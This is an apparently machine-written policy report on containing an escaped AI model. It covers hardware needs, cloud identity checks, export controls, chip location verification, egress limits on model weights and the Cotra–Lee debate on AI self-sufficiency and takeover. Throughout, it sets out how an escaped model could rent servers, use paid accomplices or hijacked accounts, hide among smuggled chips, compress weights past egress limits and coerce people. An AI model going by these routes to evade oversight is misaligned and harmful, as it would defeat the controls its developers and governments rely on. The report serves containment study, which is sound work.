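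Reinforcement learning could also teach a model new skills. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what succeeded. Most of the computation is inference to generate the attempts, which machines can do separately. Epoch AI describes a project called INTELLECT-2 in which more than 800 machines generated attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. They used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model's weights. An escaped model with access to many modest computers could therefore get better at particular tasks long before it could train a successor from scratch. It is uncertain how much better, since the method needs tasks that software can score reliably.

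### What a data centre uses up

New Carlisle's 1,037 MW covers only the computers. For companies such as Amazon, Epoch AI usually adds about 20% at peak for cooling and other equipment, which would bring the site to roughly 1,240 MW. For other companies, it usually adds 40%. If the fans or pumps stop, the chips must shut down within minutes or they will overheat.

Backup generators can power a data centre during a power cut until their fuel runs out. A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. If New Carlisle's generators run on diesel and could power the whole site, they would burn about 7.5 million litres a day, or more than 200 road tankers' worth. Data centres typically store enough fuel for a day or two, so they would need deliveries to keep running through a longer outage.

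The computers themselves break down often. In a cluster with 100,000 network links that each last five years on average, one fails about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on networks for AI clusters, uses this example to explain why training jobs of that size need constant attention. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, cites a similar rate for GPUs, with one failing every half hour in a cluster of 100,000.

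A single failure can stop an entire training run, so engineers regularly save its state and design software to continue without the broken part. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo* project goes further by dividing the chips into groups that do not wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) models 2.4 million chips, each interrupted once a year. With a conventional design, the chips would spend 18% of their time on useful work. Letting the run continue on fewer chips raises this to 40%, and dividing the chips into 16 groups raises it to 86%.

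Software can restart a failed training job, but people have to replace broken parts. *SIGMA* (2025) reports on a cluster that ran training jobs on about 2,000 accelerators. Automatic recovery greatly reduced its operators' work, and the longest run without a failure rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. Broken machines still had to wait for outside technicians.

### How long the hardware would last without repairs

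IBM found that 2–5% of its AI hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures. If nobody repaired anything and the rate stayed the same:

share still working = (1 − monthly failure rate)^months

If 2% of the machines failed each month, 78% would still work after a year, and half would have failed after just under three years. At 5% a month, 54% would still work after a year, and half would have failed within 14 months. After five years, between 5% and 30% would still work. These estimates may be too pessimistic, since some of IBM's failures could probably be fixed without new parts, but failures would also become more common as the machines aged.

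A copy of Kimi K3 on a single server would run for between 20 months and four years, on average, before the server broke. If the copy occupied four servers, as Hyperstack's did, and needed all of them, the average would fall to between five months and a year. A model with spare servers could move when one failed. Hardware failure is therefore a slow problem for an escaped copy, as long as somebody keeps the electricity and cooling going. Without people, the power would almost certainly fail before the servers did, because grids need constant operation and most power stations need fuel.

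To last for decades, a population of AI systems would also need new chips. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss this in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Google designs its own accelerators but relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them, and AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply. TSMC's factories depend in turn on quartz mines and on the companies that make silicon wafers and the machines that etch circuits into them.

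Lee doubts that textbooks would be enough to run these factories. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, since more chip production would be very profitable. She also expects later systems to be better at learning by trial and error. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he isn't sure that labour is the constraint, and he assumes that manufacturers have already automated most of the routine tasks.

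### Does AI depend on people?

All this supports an argument that AI systems could not get rid of people without destroying themselves. Cotra accepts the argument for as long as AI systems depend on people. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human suddenly died, using whatever chips, factories and robots it had. AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone in order to survive. She thinks they might get there within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

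Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee disagree largely about robots. Manufacturers already build thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them is too weak, in which case better models would make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate as well. Robot hands lack the fine sense of touch that human hands have, and a robot can't replace a human worker if its elbow motor wears out after a week.

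Lee's example is Starship, a company whose small delivery robots already seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier. They are still not everywhere, and he attributes this to maintenance, engineering and thin profits. This is good evidence that a working prototype can take many years to spread, but weaker evidence about chip factories and power stations, where an AI company could afford robots that would be unprofitable for deliveries. Cotra also considers a route that avoids humanoid robots, in which very capable AI systems direct laboratory work towards tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this technology might take decades to develop.

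Long before robots can do every job, AI systems might get people to do the rest by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Cotra guesses that sustaining the AI systems now in use takes tens of millions of people. She suggests that enough automation might reduce this to thousands, who could wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's directions without special training. A small group of coerced people or willing helpers could then be enough. Lee thinks a society run this way might be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would still need tens of millions of people. Mines, forests and telephone lines are spread across the world, and each needs somebody nearby to do the jobs that robots can't.

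Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while they still needed people for important physical work. They would then have a reason to keep people alive, but not necessarily to let them remain free.

Running a single escaped copy of a model takes far less than training one and keeping its data centre working. If the copy can pay to rent a server, the server owner's technicians will replace broken parts and the power company will supply electricity, as they would for any other customer.

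## Who controls access to the hardware, and how?

A copy of a model that can pay for the hardware it runs on still needs someone to rent it from, and five companies own most of the world's accelerators. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The unit is the H100-equivalent, so a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two. The shares are estimates because chip makers rarely publish who bought what. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among them.

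The 29% that everyone else owns would still be over four million H100 equivalents. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million. Eight B300s count as about 18, so the others' share is equivalent to roughly 240,000 eight-B300 servers, the kind that can run Kimi K3. Many of the actual chips are older and have less memory, and Chinese companies own some of them.

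The largest share of the remainder probably belongs to neoclouds, which are newer, smaller cloud companies that buy accelerators mainly to rent them out. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of data centres in operation, and Epoch AI counts dozens of others, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies own most of what those projects built. Other businesses and national laboratories also buy accelerators for their own use. Epoch AI has no separate figures for universities, private individuals or rental marketplaces, which are websites where owners rent their machines to strangers. Their shares are probably small, since a server with eight new accelerators costs several hundred thousand dollars, but even 1% of the world total would equal about 8,000 such servers.

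The owner of a chip often has little to do with the person using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Microsoft rents some of its computing power from neoclouds and then rents it out again, so the company that bills a customer may not own the machine, and neither that company nor the owner necessarily knows what the customer is running.

### Eight accelerators for a month

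Governments and companies control access to this hardware in many ways, most of which they designed to keep China from getting chips or to avoid unpaid bills. To judge how much these controls help with containment, suppose an unidentified customer, human or AI, tries to rent eight accelerators for a month.

At $2 per chip per hour, eight H100s rent for about $11,700 a month. They have enough memory for a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 or Mistral Large 4. A server with eight B300s, which can hold Kimi K3, should rent for no more than Hyperstack's 32 H100s, which cost about $46,000 a month. Neither sum is unusual for a small company.

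### What a cloud company wants to know

Most of the checks that cloud companies run on customers are meant to ensure payment. A new customer typically gives an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and software looks for signs that the card is stolen. Many providers also limit how many accelerators a new account can use, and raise the limit after the customer has paid some bills or spoken to a salesperson. Customers who want a large cluster sign a contract and may have to show that they can afford it. Some smaller rental sites accept a prepaid balance or cryptocurrency and require little more than an email address.

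Cloud companies set their own practices for checking customers, and these vary a lot. American companies cannot legally serve people on the government's sanctions lists, so many check customers' names against them, but an invented name will usually pass. US law does not require cloud companies to verify customers' identities, as it does banks. The Commerce Department proposed such a requirement for foreign customers in January 2024, but the proposal stalled.

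Export rules now impose stricter checks on a few customers. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The rule's text in the Federal Register requires the buyer to have "rigorous" procedures for knowing its own customers, so that banned users cannot reach the chips remotely. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, adds that the seller must list any intended cloud users in China and certain other countries.

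Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates them any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to a report in The Information and notes that Nvidia declined to comment. Such a list is useful for spotting a front company that wants ten thousand accelerators, but it would not include someone who rented one server six months later.

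An unidentified customer has a good chance of getting eight accelerators somewhere. Palisade's researchers easily rented single accelerators from three providers, but they paid under their own names. The largest clouds would probably refuse, or at least question, a new account that wanted eight of the latest chips at once. Smaller providers have more reason to accept. An AI agent would also need money and a way to sign up. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes tasks on opening accounts and passing identity checks.

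### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced accelerators to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The January 2026 rule covers chips that score below 21,000, including the H200, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. A B300 can perform about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 54,000, far above the rule's limit.

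For years the controls covered exports of chips but not remote access to them. A Chinese company that could not buy an accelerator could rent the same one in Malaysia, because BIS did not regard cloud computing as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give BIS power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supported the idea in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* but thought the Senate's version defined cloud services too narrowly. The bill was still in Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

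The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted without it, by attaching a condition to the chips instead of regulating the cloud service. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports accelerators or passes them on needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence too. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

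"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit covers a single data centre or several that share their work over a network. Data centres that were already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, although companies headquartered in the US are exempt.

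Reaching 12 million TPP takes more than 570 chips of the H200's class, or about 220 B300s. A Chinese company could therefore rent 27 servers with eight B300s each from one data centre without anyone needing a licence. At the speed of Marin's run, those servers would take eleven months to train Marin's model and about 167 years to repeat Grok 4's training, so the rule makes sense as a limit on frontier training. But BIS also wants to keep Chinese companies from running advanced models, and the 27 servers could run 27 copies of Kimi K3. A single copy needs only one server, which is less than 4% of the limit.

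Even a much lower limit would not stop the unidentified customer, because the rule applies only to customers from particular countries. Data centres must check who owns and controls the companies they serve, but mainly to find out whether a large customer is secretly Chinese. The rule would not cover a model that escaped from a laboratory in California and rented a server in Ohio under an American name.

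The same rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category that restricted the export of some models' weights. The Biden administration had issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days, and had also used it to create a worldwide licensing system for chips. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

Congress may soon go further. The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes three bills, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) on 9 December. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips of the B300's generation to China for at least 18 months. It also addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The MATCH Act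 would restrict the machines that make chips. The Chip Security Act concerns locating chips after they leave the country.

### Checking where a chip is

A company can measure roughly how far away a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so:

distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip's reply arrives one millisecond after a computer sends it a message, the chip cannot be more than 100 km from that computer. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows. The chip must sign its reply with a secret key that no other device has, or a decoy could answer in its place.

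*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated this with H100s. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). To achieve that accuracy, the reply has to come back within about a third of a millisecond, so the computer sending the message must be close by. Twenty miles is easily accurate enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to show which building a chip is in.

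On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but it has not said when the requirement will start. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the move as part of a wider effort to comply with export controls. According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), the software uses reply times and other server data to check whether chips are where they should be, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Those chips probably provide no more than a percent or two of the world's AI computing power.

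The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. Chipmakers could choose the method, which could include sending a person to the data centre, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if a chip moved or turned up in the wrong place.

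A location check would not affect the month's rental, because the eight accelerators would be where their owner had said they were, in a legitimate data centre, running a customer's program. Location checks could still help with containment indirectly if they reduced the number of accelerators whose location no government knows.

### Limits inside the chip and registers of clusters

Some researchers want chips to enforce limits themselves. Under one proposal, offline licensing, an accelerator would perform a set number of operations and then stop until its owner installed a new licence, signed with a key that only the manufacturer or a regulator holds. Stolen and smuggled chips would stop working when their licences ran out. Rented chips would keep working, because the cloud company would renew the licences for all its customers. A licence could stop an unidentified customer only if it depended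 on who was renting the chip, and the cloud company would still have to find that out.

Another proposal would let each accelerator exchange data quickly with only a small, fixed group of others. This would make large training runs very slow. But the group would have to include at least the eight chips in a normal server so that ordinary customers could run large models. The limit would therefore leave enough hardware to run a copy of Kimi K3.

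None of this is law. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department study further methods of securing chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Nvidia has publicly objected to off switches in its hardware because hackers and hostile governments might learn to use them. This is a serious objection to any design that lets someone disable chips remotely, since a flaw could shut down everyone's computers, including those in hospitals and banks.

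Governments could also keep a register of large clusters. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. A cluster would have needed well over 2,000 servers, each with eight B300s running at 8-bit precision, to reach that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed much stricter controls. Its 2025 draft treaty would require governments to monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A server with eight B300s would be just above that limit, while one with eight H100s could run GLM-5.2 at half the limit. Most rented servers are in data centres large enough to be on any register, so oversight of the people renting them would depend on whether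 inspectors check individual customers or only the building.

| Control | Status in December 2026 | Would it stop the month's rental? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment checks and limits on new accounts | Company practice | At some providers, unless the customer uses an established account |
| Customer lists for Nvidia | Company practice | No: neoclouds draw them up before the chips arrive |
| Export licences for chips | US law | No: they cover shipments |
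| Remote-access rule | US law since 19 November | No: it covers only certain countries' companies, above 12 million TPP |
| Fleet Intelligence | Company requirement with no start date | No: the chips are where they should be |
| Chip Security Act | Bill in Congress | No, for the same reason |
| Offline licensing | Proposal | Only if the licence depends on the customer |
| Limits on links between chips | Proposal | No: one server stays within them |
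| Register of clusters | Proposal; Trump revoked a US reporting duty in 2025 | Only if inspectors check individual customers |

### How much gets past the controls

Many restricted chips get past the export controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relays a count by SemiAnalysis that puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 GW. That much power could run about 100,000 servers with eight B300s each, or perhaps 70,000 if the figure includes cooling. SemiAnalysis sells research to the industry and has not physically verified every chip, so the true figure could be quite different. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that people are smuggling computers with its chips into China.

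The Business Times reports that US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought chips from Nvidia, helped divert them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Such cases are hard to investigate because the hardware passes through many companies in several countries. BIS has so few resources that stopping the trade "has proved almost impossible", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

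Smuggling on this scale takes buyers, freight companies and false paperwork, so it is weak evidence of what an AI agent could do alone. An escaped model would not need to smuggle chips if it could rent them. The smuggled chips matter more as a place for a model to hide, because their owners already conceal them from the American authorities and would be unlikely to report a suspicious customer.

Rented access is harder to measure, partly because much of it was legal until November. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the new rule appeared. At $2 an hour, that sum would rent more than 700,000 H100s for a year. Many of the contracts probably ran for longer, and not all of the computing power would have gone to Chinese companies. Still, the sum gives an idea of how much computing power customers rent through intermediaries. The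 new rule also covers indirect access, which suggests that BIS expects some customers to rent through someone else.

Criminals also take over other people's cloud accounts, often to mine cryptocurrency, and the victim may find out only when the bill arrives. There seems to be no good count of the accelerators used this way. Using a hijacked account for the month's rental would get around most of the provider's checks, because the account already has a real name, a history of payments and a higher limit. A victim who normally spends $200 a month would quickly notice a charge of $11,700, but a company that already rents 500 accelerators might not notice eight more, which would raise its bill by 1.6%.

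### Should cloud companies check more closely?

The obvious remedy is to make cloud companies verify the identity of everyone who rents a powerful server, as banks do for people who open accounts. The same check would apply to a thief with stolen weights, a criminal group and an AI agent, and nobody would have to work out which was applying. It needs no new chips and would cost little compared with the rent. If verifying a customer cost $50, that would be 0.4% of one month's bill for eight H100s.

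A check on single servers would also be hard to avoid by splitting an order. Under the remote-access rule, a Chinese company could rent 27 servers from each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at each. Someone who wants to run Kimi K3 at a useful speed can't split eight accelerators up this way, because the chips have to be close together.

Cloud companies worry less about the $50 than about losing customers. Neoclouds compete partly on how quickly someone can start working, and a student or small foreign company without the right documents might have to wait days or go elsewhere. If only American providers made the checks, some customers would move abroad. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, similarly warns that broad export controls push buyers towards Chinese chips. It supports location checks partly because they would let the government allow more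 exports.

Privacy is a stronger objection to some checks than to others. The CAIS Action Fund argues that timing a chip's replies protects privacy and doesn't let the government conduct surveillance. This is plausible because the method measures only distance. A passport check reveals more, but customers already accept passport checks from banks. Many would object to a provider looking at what they were running, since it might see medical records or a competitor's unreleased product. Nvidia's demand for customer lists also raises a commercial problem, because it shows the dominant supplier who its customers' customers are and what they plan to do.

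For containment, the most important objection to identity checks is that they can be evaded. A company with a real address can be a front, and a person with a real passport can be paid to rent a server for someone else. An AI agent that could persuade or pay one accomplice would therefore pass the check. The provider would still have the name of someone the police could question and know which machine that person had rented, which would help anyone who later had to find the copy and switch it off. If the agent hijacked an existing account instead, the provider's records would lead investigators only to the victim.

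The checks' usefulness would depend on how many accelerators trigger them. If they began at eight, they would cover anyone who wanted to run Kimi K3 at full speed, and probably few students or hobbyists. But GLM-5.2 might need only two accelerators, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B needs only one. A rule that covered those models would apply to nearly everyone who rents an accelerator. A threshold of eight would also become less effective each year if smaller models kept improving.

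The United States could extend such checks abroad. It already requires Chinese buyers of the H200 to screen their remote users as a condition of sale, and it could attach the same condition to every accelerator it licenses. That would cover most of the world's cloud companies, but not those that use Huawei's chips, on which Kimi K3 also runs.

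## How hard is it to get a model's weights out of a data centre?

An escaped model that had found a provider willing to rent it a server would still have to get its weights there. The weights of a closed model sit in its developer's data centres, and copying them out takes time:

transfer time = size of the weights ÷ network speed

Engineers usually give network speeds in bits per second, not bytes. A terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second. The slowest speed in the table below, 64 kilobytes per second, is roughly what a busy server needs to send customers their answers. This assumes a server with eight chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second (vLLM's figure), and about four bytes per token of English text.

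| Weights | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 MB per second | At 64 kB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 8 bits | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 10 hours | 6 days |
| A trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 11.6 days | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 18 days | 9 months |
| Ten trillion parameters at about 4 bits | 5.3 TB | 12 hours | 2 months | 2.6 years |

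Data centres often have connections of 100 gigabits per second or more. At that speed, copying out Kimi K3's weights would take about two minutes, so their size protects them only if the developer limits outgoing traffic.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit restricts how much data can leave a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they got in. The developer therefore doesn't have to foresee the method of attack, and the same limit applies to a spy, a criminal and a model trying to copy itself.

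Slowing a transfer also gives defenders more time to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a fixed chance of detection each day:

chance of going unnoticed = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days

If a security team had a 5% chance each day of noticing a transfer, it would miss an 18-day transfer 40% of the time and a nine-month transfer less than once in a million attempts. A real team's chances would vary from day to day, but a slower transfer would still give it more time to notice.

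Anthropic introduced egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave its systems, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* calls the limits "preliminary" and explains that security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic eventually wants to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. The announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't calculate how long a transfer would take.

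Compression weakens these limits by making the file smaller, and Brown and colleagues estimate that it could cut the time a theft takes from months to days. Their main tests used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the result for a frontier model is an extrapolation. They also started from 16-bit weights, which can be shrunk more than Kimi K3's mostly 4-bit ones.

Growth in legitimate traffic may be the bigger problem in the long run. Someone who gets ten pages of text a day from a model receives about 30 kB. Half an hour of speech takes about 5 MB, and video takes far more. The volume of text is growing too. Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). Most of that is probably customers' input, but if a tenth were output, Fireworks would send out about 16 TB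 a day, as much data as ten copies of Kimi K3. A theft at 1 MB per second would add only half a percent to that. A limit on each server would be much more useful than one on the whole company, because a single server normally sends out little data.

Text compresses much better than weights do, and this helps the defender. A provider that compresses its outgoing text can set a lower limit on outgoing data without inconveniencing customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a stricter design, in which the most capable models would give only very short answers to a weaker model that writes the full text for the customer.

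Egress limits restrict only data sent over the network. Kimi K3's files would fit on a portable drive, so developers also have to control who can get near the machines.

### Five levels of security

The usual standard for weight security comes from a study by RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND sorts attackers by their resources and defines a security level to match each group.

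| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A developer can make theft harder by letting fewer people and programs read the weights. RAND points out that most work with a model doesn't require unrestricted access to them. Researchers can usually work through an interface that runs the model but doesn't let them copy it. At Anthropic, two people have to authorise any access to the weights, and staff computers run only software on an approved list. The company has more than 100 such controls.

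Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or moving between machines, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them in memory before it can run the model. With confidential computing, they stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of the chip, and the chip gets the key only after proving that it is running approved software. Confidential computing is especially useful to companies like Anthropic that run their models on other companies' hardware. It doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw, since that software must be able to use the weights.

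Leading developers do not publicly state which of RAND's levels they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most were moving from level 2 to level 3, and that the most advanced might have started on level 4. Anthropic says its measures are suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers, a standard close to level 3. This standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, but not sophisticated insiders or those recruited by a state. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on LessWrong, disputes that the company meets this standard. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to settle this, because a company would weaken its defences by publishing them in detail.

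Every group on Anthropic's list of attackers is human. A model that tried to copy its own weights would be more like an insider. It might start with a lot of access, since OpenAI has already had agents with administrator access. Egress limits would still work against it if the agents inside the company could not change them.

No leading developer appears to have claimed to meet level 5. The first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in May 2026. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter post from about the same time, describes the work on level 5 as research and prototypes. It also says that security teams at AI companies want better protection but try not to slow down development.

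### What people have taken so far

No developer has publicly reported that someone copied a leading closed model's weights out of its data centre. Someone could still have done so without the developer finding out, because copying leaves the original file in place.

RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked irreversibly, and arguably a second. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within days somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model online. Both developers had given out copies, so an egress limit at their data centres would not have prevented either leak. Brown and colleagues recommend hiding a distinctive mark in the weights so that the developer can trace a leaked copy to its source. The mark takes few resources to add and works well in their tests, but it helps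 only after the weights have leaked.

Two incidents in October 2026 involved the companies with the most valuable weights. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). The engineer later pleaded not guilty. In the other incident, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026), Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that Cathedral had not reached weights, source code or conversations and had overstated the risk. As far as anyone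 has reported, neither incident tested an egress limit.

A recording device could pick up how a company trains its models, though it would be useless for stealing a terabyte of weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to RAND's earlier work, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider such know-how harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in documents, messages and people's heads. These methods are valuable too. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. But someone who stole only the methods would still need the hardware to train a model.

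### Learning from a model's answers

A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a large model's answers to many questions and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to produce similar answers. When the developer controls both models, the smaller one can also learn from the probabilities the larger one assigns to each possible next token. An outsider using an API usually gets only the text.

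Egress limits can't stop customers from collecting a model's output as training data, because that output is the product they pay for. A billion tokens take up about 4 GB, less than 0.3% of the size of Kimi K3's weights, and would cost $15,000 at Moonshot's price for K3 of $15 per million tokens. Providers can forbid the practice in their terms and close accounts that seem to be doing it, but these customers may look much like other heavy users.

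Distillation produces a different model with its own weights, which may be worse than the original. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 accused foreign companies of distilling American models, and said that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1. Both could be right about distillation, since a developer can improve a distilled model with further training. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, trained a later version on security tasks in controlled environments.

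Distillation is more certain to spread a model's abilities than to spread the model itself. A closed model trying to survive outside its developer's control would gain little if a competitor trained a different model on its answers. The distinction is less reassuring when the concern is criminal use, because criminals only need a model with the abilities they want to use.

### Publishing the weights

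Open release removes the problem of moving the weights. Z.ai announced that later version, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. It gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Then it put them on a public download page. GLM-5.3 shares a base model with GLM-5.2. If it also has the same number of parameters, its 8-bit files take up about 743 GB, which anyone with a gigabit connection can download in under two hours.

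GLM-5.3 is very good at computer security, in both defence and attack. Baptista and Chen of Reuters compared it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to selected users. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but only 54.4% on building working attacks from such flaws, against 78.0%. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can nevertheless build complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for security work. Outside security, Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the programming and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

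Z.ai told reporters that it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. Someone who runs the model elsewhere gets the refusal training with the weights but not the other protections, which depend on Z.ai's servers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer detect misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. AISI calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible". RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public.

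AISI also describes benefits of publishing weights. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, and some safety research needs direct access to weights. Z.ai argues that small security teams and the developers of free software should have strong defensive tools too. These are good reasons to publish many models. But a developer can't recall a dangerous model after publishing it, though it can always release a harmless one later.

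An agent can also download published weights to another machine, as agents have already done in tests, so the only remaining obstacle is hardware.

### How long closed models stay ahead

The best open-weight models are now between three and seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. By this method, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

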